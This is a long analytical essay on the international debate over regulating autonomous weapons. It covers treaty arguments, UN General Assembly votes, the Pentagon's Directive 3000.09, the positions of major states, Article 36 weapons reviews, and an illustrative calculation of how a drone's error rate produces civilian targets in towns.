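If autonomous weapons turn out to spare more civilians than human operators do, supporters of a treaty will face a harder problem. More civilians would then die if an army refused to use the weapons out of respect for the people it means to kill. The General Assembly's 2025 resolution, which most supporters of a treaty voted for, accepts that new technologies could help to protect civilians better "in certain circumstances". Supporters can answer that nobody has shown this for weapons that choose their own targets. If somebody did, supporters would have to choose between their principle and the civilian lives that the weapons could save.

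Although the objection is a strong reason to prohibit drones that target people, it gives hardly any reason to prohibit drones that target unmanned boats. This is partly why a two-tier treaty suits those who hold it better than a total ban does.

It also gives supporters an answer to Russia's demand that they identify something harmful that existing law permits. A drone might search an uninhabited area for enemy soldiers and attack them one by one. If it could reliably spare the wounded and those who surrender, humanitarian law would arguably allow it, yet the Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots would forbid it. A government may not agree that using this drone is wrong, but the proposed rule would clearly add something to the law. The text that supporters want to negotiate from leaves that rule out, which is awkward for them.

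### Accountability and unpredictability

Supporters also worry that nobody will be held responsible for an unlawful attack. Egypt's representative told the First Committee that humans must remain responsible for lethal force, whatever the type of weapon. Russia agrees, and assigns the responsibility to the official who orders the mission. Supporters worry that this official may not have foreseen the attack, the programmer may never have heard of the mission, and the manufacturer may have delivered exactly what the army ordered, so each can blame the others. Lawyers disagree about whether existing law already solves this problem.

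The weapons' unpredictability makes the gap more serious. In early 2026 the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, pressed the AI company Anthropic to relax its terms of use, which prohibit fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused and said frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons. The government then designated the company a "supply chain risk", and within hours a rival, OpenAI, announced its own agreement with the department. Varella cites the dispute to argue that binding law should set the limits on these weapons, because a company cannot be the last defence against a government's demands.

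The story supports her point about companies better than it supports a general claim about unpredictability. Amodei was talking about frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. A drone that attacks any radar on a given frequency is much simpler. Its operator can predict fairly well what will set it off, but may be unable to predict where that radar will be or whether there is a school next to it.

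### The cost of waiting

The urgency comes from current wars. Stop Killer Robots told governments that armies were now deploying autonomous weapons, including in Ukraine, and that reports linked military AI more broadly to serious harm to civilians in Iran and Gaza. Deen adds Lebanon and civil wars in Africa to the list.

These examples are weaker evidence than they look. Much of the military AI in question helps people find and rank targets, which does not make a weapon autonomous, and people pilot most of the drones in these wars or choose their targets. Even activists spoke in November of only a few fully independent strikes. The examples do show that armies are buying large numbers of the sensors and software that autonomous weapons need. A software change can be enough to turn a weapon that homes in on a chosen target into one that searches for its own, so the shift could happen quickly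 and without outsiders noticing.

Supporters think a treaty will be harder to get once armies rely on autonomous weapons. An army that has bought thousands of drones that search for targets, trained its troops with them and planned its defence around them has more to lose from a treaty than one that has not. Other armies will want the same weapons, and armed groups may too. The General Assembly's resolution lists an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict and proliferation to non-state groups among its concerns. The protocol on blinding lasers is a precedent for acting early, but few armies had much to lose by giving up those lasers.

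Waiting would let governments learn more about how the weapons fail and write rules that fit the weapons in use. But they would learn this from attacks on people, and a treaty with general limits on targets, area and duration does not require much knowledge of any particular weapon.

Supporters also reject the idea that new rules must be based on existing ones. In March 2026 some delegations objected to the phrase "human control" because it does not appear in existing humanitarian law. According to Varella, Pakistan replied that the safeguards should be judged by whether they meet the challenges of this century. The Red Cross told the same session that the text should restate the law, clarify how it applies, and add specific measures. Belgium complained of a "consensus spree", in which delegates kept deleting paragraphs until nobody objected, and said that the talks had to produce something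 with an effect outside the room.

Belgium's complaint points to a drawback of the supporters' strategy. For years they have accepted weaker wording in the hope of keeping the main military powers in the talks. If those powers refuse a treaty anyway, the supporters will have made these concessions for nothing.

### Counting the supporters

Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots, counts 130 states that have expressed general support for a legally binding instrument. By early September 2026 it also counted 76 that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, up from 46 at the end of 2025. Most of the new states joined in March, when the African Group backed the text. Seventy of the 76 are parties to the Convention, a majority of its 128 members. By the November conference nearly 100 countries wanted negotiations, according to The Brussels Times'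 *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026).

The two lists record different positions. A state can want a treaty but dislike the text, and some of the 76 have not explicitly said that the instrument should be binding. Both lists come from a campaign with an interest in high numbers, although anyone can check the public statements behind the second.

Joining a group statement takes little effort, so it helps to look at which states take part in the drafting. At the March session, 26 countries made five or more contributions. Thirteen of them support a binding instrument, eight do not, and five have not declared a position, a much closer division than in the overall totals. Russia spoke most often, followed by Austria, Pakistan, the United States and Brazil.

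### The General Assembly votes

The General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Members vote in the First Committee and then in the plenary, the formal meeting of the whole Assembly. Austria introduced the first resolution with 42 co-sponsors.

| Year | Stage | For | Against | Abstaining | States voting no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | First Committee | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
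| 2023 | Plenary | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| 2024 | First Committee | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2024 | Plenary | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | First Committee | 156 | 5 | 8 | Russia, the United States and three others |
| 2025 | Plenary | 164 | 6 | 7 | Russia, the United States and four others |
| 2026 | First Committee | 163 | – | – | – |

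The total for October 2026 comes from Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

Changes in the number of yes votes are a poor measure of opinion, because they depend heavily on how many states vote. In 2024, for example, the total rose from 161 to 166 when Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada voted yes in the plenary, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. From 2023 to 2025, the share of voting states in favour stayed between 90 and 93 per cent at both stages.

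Fifteen states abstained in the 2024 plenary, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, including China, India, Iran, Israel and Türkiye. Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states also abstained. All six have reason to fear Russia and may not want to limit weapons they could need against it. CADE reports that Iran and Türkiye have objected to the lack of an agreed definition, and that Türkiye has added that existing law should be enough. Both objections resemble Russia's.

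Russia voted no every time from 2023 to 2025. In 2025 the First Committee also voted on individual paragraphs. According to the UN record, Russia alone voted against the opening paragraph, which only recalls the two earlier resolutions. It also abstained on a paragraph affirming that international law applies to autonomous weapons, which no state opposed. Russia's main argument is that international law applies in full, but it probably abstained because the paragraph mentions human rights law, which it wants to keep out of the discussion.

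The Assembly votes on military AI in general separately from autonomous weapons, and reports sometimes confuse the two series of votes. In November 2025 the First Committee approved a resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted no (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). A resolution on AI in the command of nuclear weapons had much less support, with 115 votes to 8 and 44 abstentions.

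### What a yes vote means

None of these votes was for a ban, or even for a treaty. The 2024 resolution set up informal talks in New York the following year (Klare, 2024, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*). The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) goes a little further, calling on the Convention's parties to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". It sets no date for these negotiations and does not require the instrument to be binding. It only notes Guterres's calls for a binding one.

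The resolution also reaffirms that states must not use any weapon that they cannot use in compliance with humanitarian law. Russia accepts that rule too, so a government can vote yes and still believe existing law is sufficient. The paragraph on future negotiations was more contentious than most, and passed by 135 votes to 5 with 13 abstentions. The whole text received 156 votes in favor, and most of the difference came from states that did not vote on that paragraph.

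A yes vote creates no legal obligation, but it commits a state politically to continuing the work and makes later obstruction slightly embarrassing. India voted no in 2023, abstained in 2024 and voted yes in 2025. In *India's Explanation of Vote* (2025), the country's Permanent Mission to the UN thanked the sponsors for accommodating India's concerns and repeated that the Convention was the right forum. A year later, Heute's *Diese vier Staaten blockieren Killerroboter-Verbot* named India, Russia, the United States and Israel as the four states blocking binding rules.

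## The United States and the states in between

As Postnikov said, the United States opposes new international limits on autonomous weapons and has turned against most UN work on military AI. If he meant that it rejects all limits, he was wrong, because the Pentagon has had its own rules for these weapons since 2012. Those rules bind only American forces, and the US government can change them unilaterally.

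### The Pentagon's directive

The US rules are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The Department of Defense's current version (2023) requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to let the people in charge of it exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The wording is deliberately vague. In a 2018 paper cited by the Congressional Research Service (2026), the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the right level of judgment depends on the weapon's operating environment. An operator does not have to control the weapon constantly.

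In the United States, three senior officials must approve a drone that searches for its own targets before formal development can begin: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The drone needs three approvals again before the armed forces can field it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the intended environment requires repeating the approval process.

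Tests must show that the drone works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The drone must also complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for instructions. Supporters of a two-tier treaty want to make such limits compulsory for every state.

Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised autonomous ones that defend bases, crewed ships or vehicles against incoming attacks. The exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only those that attack equipment, so a drone that selects people as targets always needs senior approval. Officials could still approve such a drone, whereas the Red Cross wants it prohibited. When the Pentagon released the 2023 version of the directive, Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters that it "does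 not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported.

Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator has selected either an individual target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security points out that the directive does not specify how narrowly the operator must define the group. A drone sent after one tank column might therefore avoid the senior review, while one sent after any armoured vehicle probably would not.

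### The order to revise it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and told it to review the text every year after that. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gives few instructions about the content. The new version must keep up with advances in AI, respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policy. That policy calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A revision could loosen the senior review or tighten the testing and still comply with the order.

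Two other decisions suggest that the administration wants the government, rather than suppliers, to set limits on the use of AI. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's approval. Both measures concern the dispute with Anthropic or similar disputes.

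Three months after the deadline, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to American policy. The Pentagon has moved faster on buying drones. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' drone programmes under one headquarters. Officials want to choose its commander by 7 January and have it running by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command's stated mission is to build affordable unmanned weapons in large numbers, though many of them may be remotely piloted rather than autonomous.

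Congress may take some of these decisions away from the Pentagon. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the human-judgement rule and the review process into law. It would also require human supervision, a way to stop the weapon, and records of how it selected targets. Liang notes that the bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and that the administration wanted to cut by two-thirds the budget of the testing office responsible for much of the checking. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, although Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that it would extend the directive to mission planning. Neither draft was certain to become law, but they show that limits are still under debate even in the United States.

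### The change of vote at the United Nations

In 2024 the United States voted for General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons and on military AI, and convened a Security Council meeting on AI. In 2025 it voted against both resolutions and against a new one on AI in nuclear command systems. Its delegation said the military AI text risked "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", Klare reported.

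That is a heavy charge against a resolution whose main practical result was three days of informal talks in Geneva, but the United States objected to where such talks might lead. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) attributes the change on autonomous weapons partly to the new administration and to greater geopolitical tension. The timing supports this explanation, since the resolutions had not become much more demanding. The 2025 resolution did not repeat the previous year's order for talks in New York.

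The United States kept working in the expert group and joined the consensus on the September report, after American and Russian diplomats reportedly got several safeguards deleted (NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026)). During the drafting, it argued that human judgement and control are useful guidance for complying with humanitarian law, but that existing law does not require them as such. This explains how it can demand human judgement from its own forces and still resist an international rule on the subject. Postnikov therefore seems right that the expert group is almost the only format that still interests Washington.

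### Where American and Russian reasons differ

The United States and Russia both say existing law is enough, and both expect military benefits that could also spare civilians. Trump's memorandum says AI can enable precise operations that minimise civilian harm. Vorontsov (2026) told the UN Disarmament Commission in April that new military technology could improve compliance with humanitarian law but could also create additional risks and threats.

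The United States and Russia disagree about the UN. In explaining its 2025 vote, the United States argued against global governance of AI in principle, while Russia objects to who governs. Russia presents itself as a loyal member of the Convention. In October 2025 Vorontsov (2025), in *Statement by Russia*, called for strengthening the Convention by persuading more states to join it and its protocols and by having members carry out their existing obligations in good faith. These steps would strengthen the Convention without adding a rule on autonomous weapons.

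Each government also suspects the other of wanting an advantage. Russia fears that Western standards will lock in a Western lead in military AI. The June memorandum gives Russia some reason for this fear, since it lists "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries among its aims. It also accuses America's competitors of using military AI with little regard for human oversight. Neither government trusts the other to keep to a treaty, and each would rather be free to respond to what the other builds.

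The United States and Russia differ most sharply over standards for the weapons themselves. The Pentagon's directive requires AI in weapons to be traceable and reliable, and calls for technologies that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. The United States has imposed on itself much of what Russia refuses to accept as a common standard. But it has not proposed these standards as binding rules for all states, and the wording it reportedly helped to delete in September included "reliable". The difference between the two countries matters to an army facing their drones only as long as the Pentagon keeps its directive.

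### The standards for "responsible use"

Russia's complaint about "responsible" military AI is directed at two overlapping efforts to set standards outside the UN. Neither produces binding law.

The United States led the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It calls on governments to review the legality of military AI, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and test systems throughout their service lives. Governments should also train the people who use the systems and be able to switch off any system that behaves in unintended ways. Much of this follows the Pentagon's principles for AI. Endorsing the declaration does not require a government to give up any weapon or accept inspections.

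The Netherlands and South Korea started the second effort, a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The participants have become more specific about what they want, and the main military powers have dropped out.

| Summit | Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Joint declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
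| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | Did not sign | Did not sign |

About 60 countries supported each of the first two texts. In Spain only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed, according to a Reuters report relayed in UNN's *US and China refuse joint declaration on military AI use*. The 20 principles they endorsed affirm human responsibility for weapons with AI and encourage clear chains of command, risk assessments, robust testing and training. Governments should also share information about their national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security". A state could follow these principles and still field a searching drone, provided that it had tested the drone and someone was answerable for it.

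Explaining why so many countries refused to sign, delegates told Reuters that tensions between the United States and its European allies had made some hesitant to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised the organisers, said some governments were uneasy about endorsing more specific policies, even non-binding ones. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible restrictions but do not want to restrict themselves when their adversaries may not. His own government signed the principles anyway, but they placed little burden on it. A treaty would be a greater burden, which would make the dilemma worse.

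Russia and Israel also did not sign in Spain, Hiebert reports in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The United States had abandoned an earlier endorsement, whereas Russia had never made one, and in June Russia called the summits destructive. In a May 2023 debate, a Russian diplomat acknowledged that many delegations gave priority to human control and added, "For the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different."

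The American refusal weakens Russia's claim that responsible-use standards exist to preserve a Western lead. The United States holds most of that lead, so if the claim were true, it would have had good reason to keep supporting the standards. It may once have seen them as Russia describes and may now think it can lead without them. But France, Germany, Britain and South Korea signed without the United States, which suggests that they wanted the standards for their own sake.

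### Britain, France and Germany

Britain, France and Germany, the three largest West European military powers, all support responsible-use standards. In September 2025, France and Germany were among the 42 countries that told the expert group they were ready to negotiate on the basis of its draft, but Britain did not join them.

The 42-country statement did not specify whether the result should be legally binding, and France and Germany have reasons to prefer it that way. Since 2022 they and several other European governments have favoured outlawing weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulating others. The proposed ban is narrow and would not cover a drone that searches for targets after a commander has ordered its launch and set its limits, because that drone is not completely outside a chain of command. Regulation would have to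 cover it instead.

France and Germany also resist a single level of control for every weapon. In August 2025, according to Bruun and colleagues, they and nine other European countries wrote in a working paper that the human involvement needed to comply with the law depends on the context. For instance, a ship's defences against missiles over open sea may need less supervision than a drone over a town. This resembles the American view of "appropriate" judgement, but France and Germany are prepared to negotiate about it.

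Britain's defence ministry aims for meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement", according to The Cove, an Australian Army publication. This wording is closer to that of campaigners than to the Pentagon's. But Britain opposed binding restrictions in 2021, and has since concentrated on how existing law applies and on voluntary standards instead. The United States took much the same approach until 2025.

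Britain agreed with several treaty supporters about the scope of the talks. Like Panama and Switzerland, it argued that a weapon must identify a target in order to select it, so a definition need not require identification as a separate function. Leaving out that requirement would keep more weapons within the discussion. A government risks little by supporting a broad definition when it does not expect binding rules to follow.

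### China

China has gone further towards a ban than the other major military powers, at least in words. In April 2018 it told the expert group that it wanted a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It stressed that the ban should cover only the use of these weapons, so states could keep developing and producing them.

The 1925 Geneva Protocol similarly prohibited the use of poison gas in war but not its possession, and several governments kept large stocks in case an enemy used gas first. A ban on use alone would let China keep pace with the United States in autonomous weapons without being the first to use them. But an army that already had the weapons, and soldiers trained to use them, could break the ban overnight.

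China's definition makes the proposed ban narrower still. In a 2018 working paper, it listed five features of such weapons: they are lethal, act without human control throughout the task, cannot be stopped once started, strike indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. In 2022 it called weapons with such features "unacceptable" and those that remain under human control and that people can suspend at any time "acceptable". The ban would not cover a drone that searches for targets but has a working abort button, or one that reliably distinguishes tanks from ambulances. Few armies would want a weapon with all five features, and humanitarian law already prohibits using an indiscriminate one.

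China can therefore speak in favour of a ban without giving up much. It has abstained on the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons and did not join the 42 countries. In 2025 it insisted, with Russia, Israel and the United States, on keeping "lethal" in the name. Hiebert calls its position strategically ambiguous and cites Georgetown University research on thousands of Chinese military procurement requests since 2022. The researchers found that the armed forces were building prototypes of AI systems to identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. China's proposal never covered development, so these prototypes do not prove that the proposal was insincere.

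### India, Israel and Turkey

India opposes binding rules but has become more open to the UN resolutions, provided that the work stays in the Convention. In the drafting, it mainly wanted to limit the definition to weapons that perform all three steps of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. India and like-minded states argued that a definition without identification could include guided missiles, which armies have used for decades. The concern is reasonable, although such missiles do not select their own targets. India also questioned whether "context-appropriate human control and judgement" would apply during design and deployment as well as use. A designer cannot exercise judgement about a particular attack years in advance, so a treaty would have to settle how the requirement applies at each stage.

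Israel agrees with the United States that existing law is sufficient. It shared India's reservations about the wording on control but was initially open to a compromise, based on a Red Cross suggestion, that would keep the word "lethal" while making clear that the text also covered weapons that do not necessarily kill. Israel has longer experience with such technology than most countries. Its Harpy drone has been able to detect, attack and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s, and Just Security calls it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. A broad ban would cover weapons that Israel already has. In 2025 Israel went from abstaining on the autonomous weapons resolution to voting against it, in the same year as the United States.

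On the last day of the expert group's September 2026 session, Turkey's delegate said that the group's work should neither lead to a binding instrument nor serve as the basis for one, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Turkey was ready to accept the report as a technical reference, provided that the word "must" referred only to obligations a state already had, that references to human control did not require constant direct control, and that the report did not oblige anyone to share source code or training data.

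Turkey also noted that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the treaty that requires reviews of new weapons. It said each state should conduct legal reviews according to its own obligations, and it did not accept that the report's rules bind every state as customary law. This is awkward for Russia, which relies on those reviews as a main safeguard. A Turkish company makes the Kargu-2 drone that UN investigators found in Libya, and Turkey's statement called for protection of "industrial activities" as well as research. Turkey has supported some international work on the subject, however, co-sponsoring the 2025 resolution on military AI that Russia and the United States voted against.

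### Ukraine

Ukraine has the strongest military reason to want autonomous weapons, but also the most to fear from Russia's. It has endorsed standards for responsible use by co-sponsoring the 2025 military AI resolution and signing the principles in Spain. But it has avoided committing itself to limits on particular weapons, abstaining in the 2024 plenary vote on autonomous weapons and not joining the 42 countries that wanted to negotiate.

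That caution is easy to understand, because Russian jamming in the war makes drones that can finish an attack on their own especially valuable. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small drones. According to Just Security, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, while the drones could adjust their course after losing the signal and use onboard software to identify and prioritise targets. The Pentagon would probably call such drones semi-autonomous, but they would need few changes to attack without an operator choosing the target groups.

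Ukraine is also short of soldiers. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) reported that Kyiv wants many more armed robots to relieve its outnumbered infantry, though its efforts have been limited so far. These robots need not choose their own targets, but each one that does frees an operator for other work. If Ukraine joined a treaty that Russia refused, the treaty would restrict only the side with fewer people to spare. Ukraine would gain from a treaty that Russia also obeyed, especially one that kept drones that search for targets away from towns, but it has little reason to ask for one while Russia refuses.

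### The positions side by side

The middle column of the table shows which states joined the 42-country statement of September 2025. The statement left the legal form open, so joining it did not commit a government to a treaty.

| State | New binding rules? | Joined the 2025 call to negotiate? | Guidelines only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No | Yes, mainly its own |
| Russia | No | No | Yes, applied as each state decides |
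| Britain | Opposed in 2021 | No | Yes |
| France and Germany | Open | Yes | No |
| China | A narrow ban on use | No | Unclear |
| India | No | No | Yes |
| Israel | No | No | Yes |
| Turkey | No | No | Yes |
| Ukraine | No clear position | No | Has endorsed some |

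## Whether existing law is enough

Supporters and opponents of a treaty agree that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. Whether that law is enough depends on how much it already requires of a commander who launches one, and whether others can tell if she has complied.

### What a commander must judge before launch

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, examines these duties rule by rule. The committee wants a treaty, but it reads existing law so strictly that much of the paper helps Russia's case that existing law is enough.

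In the ICRC's view, each strike by a searching drone is an attack that begins when a person activates the drone. The commander therefore has to judge every possible strike in advance and allow for changes she could reasonably foresee, such as residents returning to a village after the shelling stops.

Lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous drone begins. If it began only when the drone fired, the duties that apply to an attack would arise when nobody could carry them out. This is a good reason to prefer the ICRC's view that it begins earlier. The amended mines protocol similarly applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine.

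The difficulty of the judgement depends mostly on the target. A tank, a warship or a military radar is military by nature and will probably still be a lawful target when the drone finds it. A civilian truck that an army has borrowed to carry troops is a lawful target only while the army uses it that way. A drone looking for trucks of that shape may find one full of fleeing civilians.

People are harder still, because a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender and one about to raise it can look much the same to a sensor, and the law protects only the first. States also disagree on what a white flag means. Belgium and France are among those that take it as surrender, while the United States and Canada take it only as a wish to negotiate. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of breaking the law.

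To judge proportionality, the commander has to compare civilian harm with military advantage without knowing where or when the strikes will happen. If she sends several drones against radars as part of one assault on an air-defence system, she may count what each strike contributes to the whole assault, but she is not allowed to do this for unrelated strikes that one drone makes on the same flight.

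The rule of precautions also limits the choice of weapon. Suppose a commander uses a drone that attacks too quickly for anyone to stop it, when a piloted drone that someone could have stopped was available. She cannot excuse herself by saying she had no time to intervene, because the law may have required her to use the piloted drone.

A commander who followed these rules would rarely send a searching drone over a town. But they are the ICRC's interpretation of the law, and that interpretation does not bind any government. The ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about which limits follow from existing law, and this is one of its main reasons for wanting a treaty.

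### How a weapons review works

Postnikov told Interfax that Article 36, which requires legal reviews of new weapons, is an especially important rule for reducing their risks. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) describes how the reviews work and where AI makes them difficult.

A state that buys a drone has to review it even if the seller's government has already done so. Some states have standing committees for these reviews, but a single official or, in principle, a commander with a legal adviser can also do them. Reviewers of AI systems usually need help from engineers, who sometimes work for the manufacturer trying to sell the weapon.

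In an Article 36 review, the reviewer first asks whether a specific treaty prohibits or restricts the weapon, and then whether a general rule does. The review covers the weapon's normal or expected use and need not consider every possible misuse. It is a legal check, with no separate test of ethics or efficiency. On Buchan's reading, it must cover all international law that binds the state, including human rights law. That reading is awkward for Russia, which relies on Article 36 but wants to keep human rights law out of the talks.

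The reviewer can approve the weapon, reject it or approve it with conditions. Buchan gives the example of an unmanned vehicle that carries a machine gun and selects its own targets. In tests it distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately when it moves slowly over stable ground in good weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can tell commanders to use it only in the conditions where it is accurate. A review can therefore impose the kind of limits that treaty supporters want, and the ICRC agrees that a rigorous review should already impose many of those limits.

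AI makes it harder to know which limits are right. Buchan warns that if engineers cannot explain how a system tells soldiers from civilians, its good test results may be "more luck than judgement". The system may have learned from biased or artificial data, or may keep learning after the tests. An enemy could change a school bus's appearance so that the software mistakes it for a military transport. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) adds that accuracy can decline over time, so rigorous testing before deployment is not enough.

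It is also unclear when a state has to repeat the review. Buchan thinks a new one is necessary only when the weapon changes materially or the state's legal obligations change. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service. The ICRC wants a new review whenever machine learning changes how a weapon selects or attacks targets. By Buchan's test, a drone would arguably not need another review if the enemy switched to different vehicles but the drone's software stayed the same, although its old test results might no longer be a reliable guide to its performance.

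States tend to keep their legal reviews of weapons secret, and Article 36 does not provide for outside inspection. Buchan accepts that states have legitimate security reasons for this, but notes that the secrecy raises doubts about how rigorous the reviews are and whether some states conduct them at all. A UN special rapporteur, Christof Heyns, called for transparency in legal reviews of robotic weapons as early as 2013, according to *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025). The campaign group Article 36, named after the provision, has suggested that states consider publishing some results and letting independent bodies help enforce compliance. France has proposed that states exchange information about their procedures, a milder step that would not reveal the reviews' findings.

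More than 170 states are parties to Additional Protocol I, but fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct weapons reviews, according to a 2019 estimate that Buchan cites. Others may conduct them without saying so. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes the procedures of nine states that answered its questionnaire, including the United States and Britain but not Russia. *International Law and Weapons Review* argues that Article 36 is broad enough to cover new military technology and lets states organise reviews as they need. This flexibility also allows two states to examine the same drone by quite different standards.

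### Which opponents of a treaty Article 36 binds

Of five governments that oppose binding rules on autonomous weapons, only Russia's is bound by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which the Soviet Union ratified in 1989.

| State | Does Article 36 bind it by treaty? | Known practice |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Yes | Says it reviews weapons throughout development and again in service |
| United States | No | Reviews weapons as a matter of policy |
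| Israel | No | Reviews weapons and recommends the practice |
| India | No | No known reviews |
| Turkey | No | No known reviews |

Some lawyers argue that every state must review its weapons, even if Article 36 does not bind it, because the Geneva Conventions oblige all states to respect humanitarian law and ensure respect for it. Buchan agrees, but he considers this duty narrower than Article 36 because it requires a review only before a weapon enters service, and only against humanitarian law. The United States has said that it does not regard Article 36 as customary law, which would bind states outside the treaty.

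The treaty requirement to review new weapons, Russia's main safeguard, therefore does not bind the United States, its main military rival. American reviews may be more thorough than Russian ones, but the US government conducts them under its own policy, which it can change. If Russia worries about American autonomous weapons, the review requirement is a poor reason for it to be content with existing law.

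### An illustrative calculation

An example with invented numbers can show what a review might miss. Suppose a drone recognises 95% of military vehicles but mistakes 5% of civilian ones for military. A commander uses it in two places, each with 1,000 vehicles, and it attacks every vehicle it identifies as military.

| | Near the front | In a town |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles present | 500 | 20 |
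| Civilian vehicles present | 500 | 980 |
| Military vehicles flagged | 475 | 19 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 25 | 49 |
| Share of targets that are civilian | 5% | 72% |

The drone is equally accurate in both places, but the town has so many civilian vehicles that wrongly flagging 5% of them produces more false targets than there are real ones. Half the targets would already be wrong in a place where one vehicle in twenty was military.

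A reviewer who tested the drone on equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles would correctly record its error rates and might approve it. A careful reviewer would also ask where the army expected to use it, and might restrict it to areas near the front. But Article 36 does not require this calculation, and other governments would not know whether anyone had done it. If the army later moved the drone to the town without changing its software, it might see no need for a new review.

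Treaty supporters want limits that deal directly with the mix of military and civilian vehicles. A limit on where the drone can operate would keep it out of the town. They also want a limit on how long it can search, because the mix can change during a flight. A drone launched over a military column may still be searching after the column has left and ordinary traffic has returned, and its results would then be similar to those in the town.

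A limit on target type would reduce the error rate itself. To bring the share of wrong targets in the town down to 5%, the drone would have to flag only one of the 980 civilian vehicles instead of 49. Restricting it to tanks, which few civilian vehicles resemble, is a more plausible way to do this than fitting a better camera. The ICRC also wants to limit the number of strikes. If the drone could make only ten in the town, it would hit about seven civilian vehicles instead of 49, although the share of wrong targets would stay the same.

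### Whether the law already forbids these attacks

Supporters of Russia's position can argue that the attack in the town is already unlawful. A commander who knows the error rates and the traffic must expect most of the targets to be civilian, so she is not directing the attack at military objectives. If she launches it anyway, she is responsible, and a commander who ignored the existing rule could also ignore a new one.

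The ICRC says that launching an autonomous weapon against enemy troop carriers is an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger strikes. Buchan's article also gives Russia some support, although he does not argue against a treaty. He thinks reviewers who are not satisfied that an AI weapon is predictable may have to limit it to stable surroundings, require direct human control or refuse to approve it.

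The attack near the front is a harder case for Russia. The commander expects the drone to hit 25 civilian vehicles, so on the ICRC's reading this attack is also indiscriminate. Another government could reply that the drone's error rate of one target in twenty may be no worse than that of pilots, and that the law requires feasible care rather than perfection. Humanitarian law sets no acceptable error rate, so two reviewers could examine the same drone in good faith and reach opposite conclusions.

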